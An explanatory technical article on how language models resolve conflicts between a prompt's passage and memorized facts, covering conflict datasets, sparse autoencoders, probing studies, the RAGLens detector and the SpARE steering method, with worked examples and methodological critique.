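# Sparse autoencoder features for conflicts between context and memorized facts in language models

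## What is a conflict between context and memory, and what is a sparse feature?

A large language model can answer a factual question from two sources. Parametric knowledge, or memory, consists of facts the model stored in its weights during training. Contextual knowledge, or context, is information from a passage in the prompt, often one that a search system retrieved. A knowledge conflict occurs when the two sources give different answers to the same question.

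*Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) opens with an example that asks whom the US fought in World War 1. The accompanying passage describes the American declaration of war in April 1917, but with "Germany" replaced by "Taiwan". A model will answer "Taiwan" if it follows the passage and "Germany" if it relies on its memory.

Developers put passages into prompts because facts stored in a model's weights go out of date, and in that case the model should follow the passage. But a retrieved passage can also contain misinformation, so neither following the passage nor relying on memory is always right. *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering* (Zhao, Devoto and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduces SpARE, a method that edits a model's internal state to push it toward either the passage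 or its memory.

### Building a conflict

Zhao and colleagues describe each test item as five parts, $(Q, E_M, M, E_C, C)$, where $E$ stands for evidence.

| Symbol | Part | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| $Q$ | question | Who did the US fight in World War 1? |
| $E_M$ | supporting passage | The US declared war on Germany in 1917 |
| $M$ | memory answer | Germany |
| $E_C$ | contradicting passage | The US declared war on Taiwan in 1917 |
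| $C$ | context answer | Taiwan |

Ju, Wang and Zhang (2026) point out in *Faithfulness-QA* that the contradiction is needed to tell whether a model follows the context or agrees with it by chance. If the passage and the model's memory agree, a correct answer could have come from either.

Two datasets supply most of these items. NQ-Swap uses a method from Longpre and colleagues that starts with Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries paired with Wikipedia passages. Software keeps only the questions whose answer is a person, date, number, organization or location. In the basic version, it then replaces every mention of the original answer in the passage with a random answer of the same type from the dataset, and leaves the rest of the passage unchanged.

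Swapping answers this way is easy, but it can leave a passage inconsistent. In a passage on the lingerie company Victoria's Secret, the founder Roy Raymond becomes Patrick Denham while his wife remains Gaye Raymond. Hong, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Why So Gullible?*, found mismatches of this kind in 27.5% of the swapped passages they checked. One passage about the 1995 season of the Buffalo Bills, an American football team, had moved it to "between 1652 and 1674". Newer data has the same problem. One of the 99,094 items in Ju and colleagues' dataset places a birth in "Amritsar, Illinois". When Longpre and colleagues asked human graders to find the answer in 80 to 100 swapped passages, the graders picked the intended one 82% of the time, compared with 91% for unaltered passages. A model that missed $C$ in up to 18% of such items would therefore do no worse than these graders.

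With Macnoise, Hong and colleagues tried to make the conflicting passages more natural. They had GPT-4 rewrite each evaluation passage to support a different answer, while keeping the details that appear in the question, staying about the same length and removing the original answer. In the Macnoise version of the Victoria's Secret passage, the founders are John and Gaye Thompson, and the rest of the story fits them. A manual check of 146 rewritten passages found no mismatches. However, they also told GPT-4 to use a completely different style from the original, so $E_C$ can differ from $E_M$ in style as well as in its answer. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the passages are still synthetic.

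A swapped passage contradicts the dataset, but it contradicts the model only if the model has memorized a different answer, so an item can be a conflict for one model and not for another. If a model never learned who founded Victoria's Secret, "Patrick Denham" conflicts with nothing in its weights, and giving that name as the answer is plain reading comprehension. The experimenter must therefore first ask $Q$ without any passage, which is called a closed-book test. A companion paper, *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (Zhao, Du and colleagues, 2024), defines $M$ as the model's answer in this test. For SpARE, Zhao and colleagues describe the check for a held-out set of 128 items per dataset and model, all of which the model could answer correctly closed-book.

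Other filters vary in quality. Longpre and colleagues kept questions that a model answered correctly with the original passage in the prompt, but a model with no relevant memory could pass this test by reading the passage. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) kept items where the model still gave the original answer after the swap. This is stronger evidence of memory, since the passage should no longer contain that answer, but it leaves only the cases where the model ignored its context.

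### Comparing prompts and comparing behaviour

With such items in hand, a researcher can make two comparisons that are easy to confuse.

**Conflict against no conflict** compares two sets of prompts, $D_{E_M}$ and $D_{E_C}$, which contain the same questions paired with $E_M$ and $E_C$ respectively. Anything in the model's activations that distinguishes the two sets is a conflict signal, and both papers by Zhao and colleagues report finding such signals.

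**Context answer against memory answer** compares prompts by the model's output. All the prompts come from $D_{E_C}$, so they all contain a conflict. $D_C$ holds those the model answered with $C$, and $D_M$ holds those it answered with $M$. Anything in the activations that distinguishes $D_C$ from $D_M$ is a selection signal.

A conflict signal is not necessarily a selection signal. A feature could activate strongly on every Taiwan-for-Germany passage but be useless for predicting the model's answer, because it would be equally active in $D_C$ and $D_M$. Someone who wants to change the answer needs the selection signal.

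Each comparison can also mislead in its own way. $D_{E_M}$ and $D_{E_C}$ contain different text, so a classifier might detect awkward swaps or GPT-4's style instead of the conflict. $D_C$ and $D_M$ avoid that problem, but they contain different questions, sorted according to the model's own behaviour. If date questions ended up mostly in $D_M$, a feature for dates would look like a feature for using memory. This is plausible because when Longpre and colleagues replaced dates and numbers with names, a deliberately absurd swap, their model kept the original answer at least 83% of the time on questions close to its training data.

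### From a hidden state to sparse features

The activations in question are mostly those of the residual stream. A transformer, the architecture behind these models, splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each token position. Every layer reads this vector and adds to it. Leaving out the normalization steps, the update at layer $l$ is

$$\mathbf{h}^{l} = \mathbf{h}^{l-1} + \mathbf{a}^{l} + \mathbf{m}^{l},$$

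where $\mathbf{a}^{l}$ is the output of the attention block, which brings in information from other positions, and $\mathbf{m}^{l}$ is the output of the feed-forward block, which works on one position at a time. The running sum is the residual stream, and its value after a given layer is the hidden state $\mathbf{h}$. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, two of the models in these experiments, it consists of 4,096 numbers.

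Zhao and colleagues take their measurements at the last token of the prompt. The model has processed both the question and the passage by then, and the hidden state there leads directly to the first token of the answer. Each item therefore gives one vector per layer, taken before the model generates any of its answer.

A single number in that vector rarely has a meaning of its own. Many concepts share the same coordinates, so a change to one coordinate disturbs several of them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, separate network that rewrites the hidden state in terms of a much larger set of directions, only a few of which are in use at a time. It has an encoder and a decoder:

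$$\mathbf{z} = \sigma\left(\mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}(\mathbf{h} - \mathbf{b}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}\right)$$

$$\hat{\mathbf{h}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i\,\mathbf{f}_i$$

The encoder turns $\mathbf{h}$ into a list $\mathbf{z}$ of $n$ non-negative activations. The activation $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, and the decoder vector $\mathbf{f}_i$ is the direction that the feature adds to the hidden state. The vectors $\mathbf{b}$ and $\mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}$ are learned offsets, $\sigma$ is an activation function, and the sum $\hat{\mathbf{h}}$ is the SAE's approximation of $\mathbf{h}$. For both Llama models, $n$ is 131,072, which is 32 times the dimension of the hidden state.

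The autoencoder is trained to keep both the reconstruction error $\|\mathbf{h} - \hat{\mathbf{h}}\|^2$ and the number of activations above zero small. For a dictionary of fixed size, reducing one usually increases the other, and this tradeoff depends heavily on $\sigma$.

A toy SAE shows why. Suppose the hidden state is $\mathbf{h} = (3, 4)$ and the dictionary has three features with decoder vectors $\mathbf{f}_1 = (1, 0)$, $\mathbf{f}_2 = (0, 1)$ and $\mathbf{f}_3 = (0.6, 0.8)$. With the offsets set to zero, the encoder measures how far $\mathbf{h}$ extends along each vector and gets 3, 4 and 5. But $\mathbf{h} = 5\,\mathbf{f}_3$, so the ideal description uses only the third feature.

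- **ReLU** sets negative readings to zero and keeps the rest. All three features stay on, and the reconstruction is $(6, 8)$, twice what it should be. An encoder offset of $-4$ would switch off the first two features, but it would also cut the third from 5 to 1 and give $(0.6, 0.8)$, the right direction at a fifth of the length.
- **TopK** keeps the $k$ largest readings and sets the others to zero. With $k = 1$ only the 5 survives, and the reconstruction is exact.
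- **JumpReLU** gives each feature a threshold $\theta_i$. Readings below it become zero and readings above it pass through unchanged. With every threshold at 4.5, the result is again exact.

In this example, a single offset in ReLU sets both whether a feature is on and how strong it is. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) designed JumpReLU to fix this problem in *Jumping Ahead*. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) had already addressed it in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* with TopK, which also lets the researcher choose the number of active features in advance. But TopK keeps only the largest activations, so a feature can drop to zero because others grew, even if its own reading didn't change. For this reason, *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) describes replacing TopK with JumpReLU after training, so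 that each activation could be computed independently of the rest.

A switch like this may explain why two papers disagree about the SAE that the research group EleutherAI released for Llama-3-8B. Zhao and colleagues list its activation function as ReLU, while Zhang and colleagues list it as TopK. Zhao and colleagues also list ReLU for their own Llama-2-7B SAE, which they say they trained with TopK, so they may have switched to ReLU when they ran it. If so, more features would have been active than in training. Both papers list JumpReLU for the SAE for Gemma-2-9B, the other model they share. That SAE also has 131,072 features.

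### Steering, and scoring the answer

Steering means changing a model's behaviour by editing its hidden states while it runs and leaving its weights alone. In the simplest form the experimenter picks a feature and adds its decoder vector:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\,\mathbf{f}_i$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength, and a minus sign would reverse the direction. Later layers receive $\mathbf{h}'$ instead of $\mathbf{h}$. Many SAEs, including the *Llama Scope* (2024) set for Llama-3.1-8B, keep every decoder vector at length 1, and for these $\alpha$ is also the distance the hidden state moves. The same formula works with a dense direction, which is a vector computed from hidden states without an SAE.

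Adding to the original hidden state is safer than replacing it with the SAE's reconstruction, which always loses some information. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's hidden states with reconstructions from an SAE with 16 million features, its predictions got worse, to about the level of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

Still, editing one feature can change the readings for others. Adding $2\,\mathbf{f}_1$ to the toy hidden state gives $(5, 4)$. This raises the reading for the first feature from 3 to 5, as intended, but it also raises the reading for the third from 5 to 6.2, because the two directions overlap. Some overlap is also unavoidable in real dictionaries, because a space of 4,096 dimensions has room for at most 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, and the dictionary holds 131,072.

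Zhao and colleagues judge whether steering worked by exact match, which counts an answer only if it agrees with the reference string. $\text{EM}_C$ is the percentage of items where the model gives $C$, and $\text{EM}_M$ is the percentage where it gives $M$. Without steering, Llama-3-8B had an $\text{EM}_C$ of 42.7 and an $\text{EM}_M$ of 26.6 on NQ-Swap, so about 31% of its answers matched neither.

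Longpre and colleagues sorted 40 such answers from ordinary same-type swaps by hand. Nearly half were invented and appeared nowhere in the passage. For example, given a text in which "El Pollo Loco" means "Chile", the model answered "the oiled bird". Another 17.5% were unrelated bits of the passage. A fifth were really $M$ or $C$ in a form that exact match rejects, such as "the astros" for "the Houston Astros". The sample is small and comes from an older model, T5, but the same things can happen with any model that writes its answer freely.

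This third group matters when reading any result. Longpre and colleagues also report a memorization ratio, the number of memory answers divided by the number of memory and context answers together, which leaves the third group out. For the unsteered Llama-3-8B, it would be 38%. An edit that turned half of the context answers into nonsense would raise it to 56% without producing any more memory answers, so $\text{EM}_M$ would not change. Zhang and colleagues avoid the strictness of exact match by having another language model, Qwen3-14B, judge each answer, but this puts their percentages on a different scale from Zhao and colleagues'.

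## Can a conflict be detected inside the model?

Researchers often test what information a hidden state contains by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of the prompt from the hidden state. If the probe also works on prompts it was not trained on, the hidden state contains something that correlates with that property. Before trying any steering, Zhao and colleagues trained probes to find out whether a conflict can be detected in the hidden states, and at which layers.

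Their probe is a logistic regression. It multiplies each coordinate of an activation $\mathbf{x}$ by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

$$P(\text{conflict}\mid\mathbf{x}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{w}}}$$

Training looks for the weights $\mathbf{w}$ that minimize

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log P(y\mid\mathbf{x}) + \lambda\|\mathbf{w}\|_1, \qquad \lambda = 3\times 10^{-4},$$

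where $y$ is the correct label. The second term is an L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute weights times a constant, and it pushes many of the weights to zero. Without a penalty, a probe with 4,096 weights could easily fit accidents of its training set.

The prompts came from $D_{E_M}$ and $D_{E_C}$, so the probe had to tell supporting passages from contradicting ones. The training and test data shared no questions. Zhao and colleagues trained separate probes on the hidden state, attention output and feed-forward output of each layer, always at the last token. They repeated every run with 20 random seeds and averaged the scores.

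In Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers, Zhao and colleagues found that the probes did no better than guessing in the early layers. Scores began to rise around layer 8 and peaked at layer 14, with a best accuracy of about 90%. After that, the hidden-state probes got slightly worse, while those on the attention and feed-forward outputs dropped well below them. Zhao and colleagues interpret this gap as the hidden state continuing to carry a signal that later blocks no longer add to, which is possible because the residual stream is a running sum. Llama-2-7B peaked at layers 13 to 14 on NQ-Swap, Macnoise and a third dataset, ConflictQA. Gemma-2-9B showed the same rise and fall on NQ-Swap.

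The metric for Gemma was AUROC (often shortened to AUC), the probability that a classifier gives a higher score to a randomly chosen conflict than to a randomly chosen case without one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

These probes use dense activations, not SAE features. The L1 penalty makes the probe's weights sparse, but those weights apply to raw coordinates, each of which mixes many concepts. A direction that separates the two sets at 90% could match a single SAE feature or combine small contributions from hundreds of them. The result also doesn't show whether the model uses the signal, since a probe can find information that has no effect on the output.

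### Conflict or odd text?

The 90% may reflect the contradiction with the model's memory, or only the fact that swapped passages read oddly.

Obvious mismatches can't explain the whole score. Hong and colleagues found that 27.5% of swaps leave mismatched details. If half the prompts contained a swap, a probe that caught only the swaps with mismatched details and raised no false alarms would be right about 64% of the time.

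Subtler oddities are harder to rule out. Each replacement is a random answer of the same type, so most swapped passages probably contain a name that rarely occurs in similar text. Language models learn by predicting text, so their hidden states could well reflect that a name is unlikely even if the model never learned the fact in question.

Zhao and colleagues' controls only partly address this. Keeping test questions out of training stops the probe from memorizing particular passages, but it could still learn what odd swaps have in common across questions. Macnoise removes most of the mismatches, but a probe trained on it could learn GPT-4's style instead. Zhao and colleagues also report each dataset separately, without testing a probe trained on one dataset on another, so each probe may have relied on a cue specific to its dataset.

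*Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) comes closer to such a test. Its system, ProbeRAG, splits a passage into single statements and probes the model's hidden state for each one. The probe is trained on MQuAKE, a dataset built for editing the facts stored in a model, and learns to label facts from before an edit as aligned with memory and facts from after it as conflicting. The other three columns show how well the probe does on conflict datasets it was not trained on.

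| Probe for | MQuAKE | FaithEval | ConFiQA | SQuAD with conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 97.3% | 86.7% | 87.5% | 82.2% |
| Qwen2.5 | 96.5% | 82.8% | 84.3% | 79.6% |
| Mistral-v0.3 | 98.4% | 87.4% | 88.8% | 82.6% |

Accuracy falls by 10 to 17 points on new data, so part of the MQuAKE score probably came from peculiarities of that dataset. But most of the accuracy carries over, which is good evidence that the probe isn't just picking up on one dataset's style. It is weaker evidence that the probe detects conflicts rather than implausible statements, because the new datasets also rely on made-up or altered facts, and a probe that detected only implausibility could do well on all of them.

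*Beyond Black-Box Interventions* also claims that aligned and conflicting statements are linearly separable, meaning that a flat boundary can divide their hidden states. Its evidence is a t-SNE plot, which distorts the space by reducing the hidden states to two dimensions, so two clusters in the plot don't establish a flat boundary in the original space. The standard ProbeRAG probe has three layers, so its accuracy doesn't establish one either. The logistic regression of Zhao and colleagues is better evidence because it can only learn a flat boundary.

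In the same plots, the two clusters become less distinct when irrelevant text surrounds the statement. This is why ProbeRAG filters the passage first, and it suggests that a probe tuned on clean passages may do worse on passages that a real search system retrieves.

Results on knowledge conflicts in code generation are less consistent. *That's Deprecated!* (2025) reports four series of layer-by-layer probe accuracies for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Two of them climb from between 62% and 67% at layer 0 to above 99% at the last layer. The other two stay close to 50% at most layers. The highest value in either is 80.65% at layer 20, and two layers later that series is back at 50%. Picking the best score from 32 layers tends to overstate the signal, especially when the surrounding layers score much lower. The peak that Zhao and colleagues found is more convincing in this respect, because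 their scores rise and fall gradually.

Two further tests would do more to settle what the probes detect.

- **Odd text without a conflict.** Take questions the model cannot answer closed-book and swap the answers in their passages as usual. The text is just as odd, but it contradicts nothing in memory. A conflict probe should treat these passages like unaltered ones, whereas an oddness probe would flag them as often as any other swap.
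- **A conflict without odd text.** Take facts that changed after the model's training and use real, unedited passages about them. The text is natural and true, but it contradicts what the model has stored. Here only a conflict probe should react.

Zhao and colleagues report neither. Until someone runs both, the safest reading is that the middle layers carry a signal that accompanies artificial conflicts, and that an unknown part of that signal is a reaction to unlikely text.

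### Predicting which answer the model will give

Zhao and colleagues trained the same kind of probe to separate $D_C$ from $D_M$. Every prompt in both sets contains a conflict, so odd text is much less of a confound. On NQ-Swap, the probe for Llama-3-8B improved up to layer 16. With Macnoise or Llama-2-7B, the best layer was around 17. A probe can therefore partly predict the model's choice between context and memory before the model starts to answer.

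The conflict signal peaks at layer 14 and the selection signal two or three layers later, so Zhao and colleagues suggest that the model detects the conflict before it selects a source. The order of the peaks fits this account but doesn't show that the second signal depends on the first. The model also assembles the first token of its answer in the hidden state at the last token. A probe that read this emerging answer would improve with depth even if the model never detected a conflict.

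The accuracy of this probe also needs a different baseline. Unsteered Llama-3-8B gives more context answers than memory answers on NQ-Swap, so a rule that always predicts the context answer would be right 62% of the time unless the experimenter balances the two groups. Zhao and colleagues also plot AUROC, on which the same rule would score 0.5. Neither score corrects for the fact that $D_C$ and $D_M$ contain different questions.

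The two groups also differ in the shape of their hidden states. Zhao and colleagues measured this with kurtosis, the Hoyer index and the Gini index. They call the property skewness, but it isn't skewness in the usual sense of a lopsided distribution. All three numbers are high when a few coordinates are much larger than the rest. The Hoyer index of a vector with $d$ coordinates is

$$\text{Hoyer}(\mathbf{h}) = \frac{\sqrt{d} - \|\mathbf{h}\|_1 / \|\mathbf{h}\|_2}{\sqrt{d} - 1},$$

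where $\|\mathbf{h}\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values and $\|\mathbf{h}\|_2$ is the ordinary length. The vectors $(5,5,5,5)$ and $(10,0,0,0)$ both have length 10, but the first has a Hoyer index of 0 and the second has an index of 1.

In unsteered Llama-3-8B, Zhao and colleagues found that hidden states were more concentrated in this sense when the model then used the context. The difference appeared from layer 19 onwards, and from layer 17 in Llama-2-7B. The pattern also held on Macnoise. The attention and feed-forward outputs did not show it. The two groups of hidden states also did not differ clearly in $\|\mathbf{h}\|_1$ or $\|\mathbf{h}\|_2$. The Hoyer index depends only on the ratio of these two norms, so the difference in shape must be small compared with how much the norms vary from prompt to prompt.

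Layer 19 comes after the layers where the selection probe performs best, so the concentration is more likely a result of the model's choice than a cause of it. Zhao and colleagues leave the explanation to future work.

A later study complicates the picture. Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, compared prompts with truthful and counterfactual passages on Qwen2.5-3B. This is the comparison of conflict against no conflict, whichever answer the model gives. They looked at the last token in the final layer, and their main measure is top-$k$ energy, the share of the squared length that lies in the largest $k$% of the coordinates:

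$$S_{\text{Top-}k}(\mathbf{h}) = \frac{\sum_{i\in\mathcal{T}_k} h_i^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{d} h_i^2}$$

Here $\mathcal{T}_k$ is the set of those largest coordinates. With a conflict, top-5% energy was higher by about 0.06 and the Hoyer index by about 0.04 (both $p < 2\times10^{-19}$). Jin and colleagues call such hidden states sparser, but this sparsity is in the raw coordinates and has no direct connection with SAE features.

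However, hidden states also became more concentrated whenever Jin and colleagues made a task harder, whether by using more difficult math problems, giving multiple-choice questions 15 or 20 options instead of 10, or lengthening the input from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens. So a concentrated hidden state is not a specific sign of conflict. It also wouldn't be a good way to detect conflict in a single prompt, since they describe the effect as noisy for individual examples and clear only across a dataset.

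Jin and colleagues attribute the effect to familiarity. When they trained a small model from scratch on artificial facts, its hidden states became spread out for patterns it had mastered but stayed concentrated for less familiar inputs. Familiarity could also explain part of what Zhao and colleagues saw. A model is more likely to stick to its memory on facts it knows well, so $D_M$ may contain the more familiar questions, and that alone would make their hidden states more spread out. This explanation doesn't fit perfectly, because Jin and colleagues see their effect mainly in the final layer, while the effect Zhao and colleagues found in Llama-3-8B starts at layer 19. Comparing context and memory answers on questions the model knows equally well would test whether familiarity explains the difference.

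### A detector built on sparse features

None of the results so far involve an SAE. Xiong, He and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders*, did build a detector from SAE features, which they call RAGLens. Its target is different, though. It flags answers that the passage does not support, which overlaps with knowledge conflict but isn't the same thing. For a model that remembers "Germany", the cases look like this:

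| Passage | Answer | Knowledge conflict? | Unsupported answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US declared war on Germany | Germany | no | no |
| The US declared war on Taiwan | Taiwan | yes | no |
| The US declared war on Taiwan | Germany | yes | yes |
| A news story that gives no age | "at the age of 34" | no | yes |

A conflict detector should flag the case in the second row but not the one in the fourth, while RAGLens should flag the fourth but not the second.

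RAGLens works on a finished answer. The model reads the question, the passage and the answer, and the SAE turns the hidden state at each answer token $t$ into feature activations $z_{t,k}$. For Llama-2-7B, Xiong and colleagues used the SAE that Zhao and colleagues had released, at layer 15. They then reduced each feature to a single number per answer, its highest activation on any token:

$$\bar z_k = \max_{t} z_{t,k}$$

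Taking the maximum over tokens suits the task because an unsupported detail often occupies only a few words. On the question-answering part of the RAGTruth dataset, the detector had an AUC of 0.884 with the maximum and 0.810 with the last token alone.

The next step picks features by mutual information, which measures how much knowing $\bar z_k$ reduces uncertainty about the label $\ell$ (supported or unsupported):

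$$I(\bar z_k;\ell) = H(\ell) - H(\ell\mid\bar z_k)$$

Here $H(\ell)$ is the uncertainty about the label in bits, and $H(\ell\mid\bar z_k)$ is the uncertainty that remains once $\bar z_k$ is known.

If half the answers in a set are unsupported, a feature that is on for every unsupported answer and off for the rest provides 1 bit of information about whether an answer is supported, which is the maximum. A feature that is on for 80% of the unsupported answers and 20% of the supported ones provides 0.28 bits. One that is on equally often for both provides none. Real activations are continuous, so Xiong and colleagues sorted them into 50 bins to estimate how much information each feature provides. They kept the 1,000 features with the highest estimates, under 1% of the Llama-2-7B dictionary.

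The classifier is a generalized additive model:

$$g\big(\mathbb{E}[\ell\mid\tilde{\mathbf z}]\big) = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{1000} f_j(\tilde z_j)$$

Each selected feature $\tilde z_j$ gets its own curve $f_j$, the curves are added to a constant $\beta_0$, and $g$ relates the total to a probability. Replacing the curves with straight lines, as in logistic regression, lowered the AUC from 0.884 to 0.847 on the same question-answering data. The additive form also shows how much each feature contributed to a prediction. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, feature 22790 tends to activate on unsupported numbers and dates, and its curve rises steadily.

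Xiong and colleagues compared RAGLens with detectors based on prompting, the model's uncertainty and its internal states. The table gives AUCs on each model's own answers, which people had labelled.

| Model | Dataset | RAGLens | Best other detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | RAGTruth | 0.841 | 0.746 |
| Llama-2-7B | Dolly | 0.876 | 0.795 |
| Llama-2-13B | RAGTruth | 0.896 | 0.850 |
| Llama-2-13B | Dolly | 0.857 | 0.842 |

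RAGLens performs best in all four settings, though only narrowly in the last. How well it transfers depends on the training data. With Llama-2-7B, a detector trained on RAGTruth, which mixes several tasks, had an AUC of 0.80 on AggreFact, a set of news summaries. A detector trained on AggreFact had an AUC of 0.53 on RAGTruth, barely above guessing.

When Xiong and colleagues replaced the SAE features with raw coordinates of the hidden state and kept the rest of the method, the detector performed about as well as long as it could use many dimensions. With fewer dimensions, its performance dropped faster on raw coordinates than on SAE features. The SAE therefore seems to concentrate the signal in fewer dimensions without adding information, which is expected because it computes its features from the hidden state.

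On Llama-3.2-1B, the detector did better with the encoder's values from before the activation function, which sets most of them to zero. Accuracy on RAGTruth was 78.1% with these values and 76.1% with the sparse activations. The gap was much larger on TofuEval, a set of meeting summaries, where accuracy was 68.7% and 56.4%. Some of the useful signal was evidently in the small values that the activation function removes.

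Xiong and colleagues also ran a control that the conflict probes lack, though only in a few case studies. They edited the passage while keeping the answer fixed. In one case, the passages give 235 to 240 degrees Fahrenheit for the "soft ball" stage of candy making and 245 to 250 for the "firm ball" stage. The answer wrongly gives 245 to 250 for soft ball, and feature 37877 in Llama-3.1-8B activates strongly on those numbers. The activation dropped when they edited the passage to agree with the answer, and also when they removed the passages. Since the answer's wording stayed the same, the feature must depend on how the answer relates to the passage.

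A detector built on Llama-2-7B's features and trained on AggreFact reached an AUC of 0.83 on that dataset. This is not evidence about the choice between context and memory, because the summaries in AggreFact were written by older models such as T5 and BART. Llama-2-7B's features can only reflect a mismatch that the model detects while processing those summaries.

Xiong and colleagues mostly used the detector to request revisions. When they showed Llama-2-7B which parts of its answers RAGLens had flagged and asked it to try again, the share of answers that human annotators judged unsupported fell from 71% to 56% in a sample of 45. They also edited features directly. In one example, the model had to continue the words "at the age of" when the passage gave no age. It wrote "30" with feature 22790 set to −20, "25" at 0, and "an unspecified age" at 20. Raising a feature that correlates with invented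 numbers therefore prevented one. This is a single feature in a couple of examples, but it shows that a feature's correlation with an error is not a reliable guide to whether to raise or lower it.

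## How does SpARE make a model follow its context or its memory?

SpARE, short for Sparse Auto-Encoder-based Representation Engineering, can steer a model to answer from either its context or its memory. Zhao and colleagues give an example in which Llama-2-7B reads a passage about the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton that mentions his 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. When asked what notable award he is known for, the model answers "Nobel Prize in Physics" if steered toward the passage and "Turing Award" if steered toward memory. In a second example, the passage also claims that Hinton wrote the song "Shake It Off". When asked who wrote it, the model answers "Geoffrey Hinton" if steered toward the passage and "Taylor Swift" if steered toward memory.

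A passage in the context may be more up to date than the model's memory, or it may be wrong. SpARE can't distinguish these cases, so the user has to decide which source to trust. SpARE then makes the model more likely to answer from that source.

### Sorting prompts and averaging their features

SpARE first finds features associated with following the context and with following memory. Zhao and colleagues start with conflict prompts, $D_{E_C}$. Each prompt begins with three worked examples that show the model how to format its answer. These examples use the memory answer $M$ and the passage supporting it, $E_M$, so they don't indicate which source to prefer in a conflict. After the model answers every prompt, the researchers put the prompts with context answers in $D_C$ and those with memory answers in $D_M$, and leave out the rest.

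For each prompt, Zhao and colleagues run the hidden state at the last token through the SAE for that layer, which gives one activation for each of the 131,072 features. They then average each feature's activations separately over the prompts the model answers from context and those it answers from memory, producing two vectors, $\bar{\mathbf{z}}_C$ and $\bar{\mathbf{z}}_M$.

The average is weighted by the model's confidence. For a prompt in $D_C$ with hidden state $\mathbf{h}$, the weight before normalization is

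$$\lambda_C = \frac{\log P(C\mid\mathbf{h})}{\log P(C\mid\mathbf{h}) + \log P(M\mid\mathbf{h})},$$

and the formula for $D_M$ swaps the two answers in the numerator. Zhao and colleagues describe this as a way to highlight the activations related to the behavior, but the formula as printed does the opposite of what one would expect. If the model gives $C$ a probability of 0.9 and $M$ a probability of 0.05, the weight is 0.03. If the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.4, it is 0.43. The hesitant answer therefore counts about 13 times as much as the confident one, because the logarithm of a probability near 1 is close to zero. Either the code uses a different formula or the averages depend mostly on uncertain answers. It probably matters little, since Zhao and colleagues found only a slight improvement over a plain average.

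### Scoring each feature

The averages also contain many features that have nothing to do with the choice of source. If two of the questions in $D_C$ are about American football, a football feature will have an average above zero in that group. SpARE filters out such features by their mutual information with the answer, the same measure that RAGLens uses. Written in terms of probabilities, it is

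$$I(Z_i;Y) = \sum_{z}\sum_{y\in\{C,M\}} P(z,y)\,\log\frac{P(z,y)}{P(z)\,P(y)}$$

Here $Z_i$ is the activation of feature $i$ and $Y$ is the answer the model gave. The fraction divides how often an activation and an answer occur together by how often they would by chance. If $Z_i$ and $Y$ are independent, every fraction is 1 and every logarithm is 0, so the score is 0.

Suppose a feature is active in 80 of 100 context answers and 20 of 100 memory answers. Treating it as simply on or off gives four combinations:

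| | Context answer | Memory answer |
|---|---|---|
| Feature on | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Feature off | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The feature is on half the time and the answer comes from context half the time, so chance would put 0.25 in every cell. With logarithms to base 2, the score is

$$I = 2\times 0.4\log_2\frac{0.4}{0.25} + 2\times 0.1\log_2\frac{0.1}{0.25} = 0.542 - 0.264 = 0.278 \text{ bits}.$$

By the same calculation, a football feature that is on for two of the 100 context answers and none of the memory answers gets only 0.01 bits.

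Zhao and colleagues scored features with an estimator for continuous values, *mutual_info_classif* from the Python machine-learning library scikit-learn, because counting features as on or off would miss some useful ones. For example, a feature that always has an activation of 5 before a context answer and 1 before a memory answer predicts the answer perfectly, but its on/off score would be zero because it is never off. The estimator uses the distances between neighboring data points. Roughly, a feature gets a high score if prompts with similar activations tend to have the same type of answer.

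scikit-learn returns scores in nats, which use the natural logarithm, so 0.278 bits becomes 0.193. The unit doesn't affect the ranking. The library also warns that treating continuous values as discrete, or the reverse, usually gives incorrect results. SAE activations are partly both, because they are exactly zero on most prompts and vary continuously on the rest. Zhao and colleagues don't report how well the estimator handles this.

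A high score doesn't show that a feature causes the answer. It may only reflect differences between the questions in $D_C$ and those in $D_M$. The formula also can't detect duplicates, because it scores features one at a time. Two identical features would each get 0.278 bits, although knowing both reveals no more than knowing one. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) says this kind of statistical selection is not optimal for steering, and Zhang and colleagues found that many of the features SpARE selects are redundant.

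### Choosing how many to keep

SpARE ranks the features of each layer separately and keeps the smallest number $k$ whose scores add up to a share $K$ of that layer's total:

$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} I(Z_i;Y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} I(Z_j;Y)} \ge K$$

If the scores in a layer added up to 20 bits and $K$ were 0.07, the selected features' scores would have to total at least 1.4 bits. Five features with 0.278 bits each would total only 1.39, so SpARE would keep a sixth.

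Zhao and colleagues use a share of the total mutual information because they expect the same $K$ to work for SAEs of the same type, even if the number of features differs. However, the total includes estimation noise. True mutual information can't be negative, so scikit-learn replaces negative estimates with zero, which removes values that would help offset the positive errors. Across 131,072 features, these small positive errors could add up to a large part of the total, and a given $K$ would then keep more features when the estimates are noisier.

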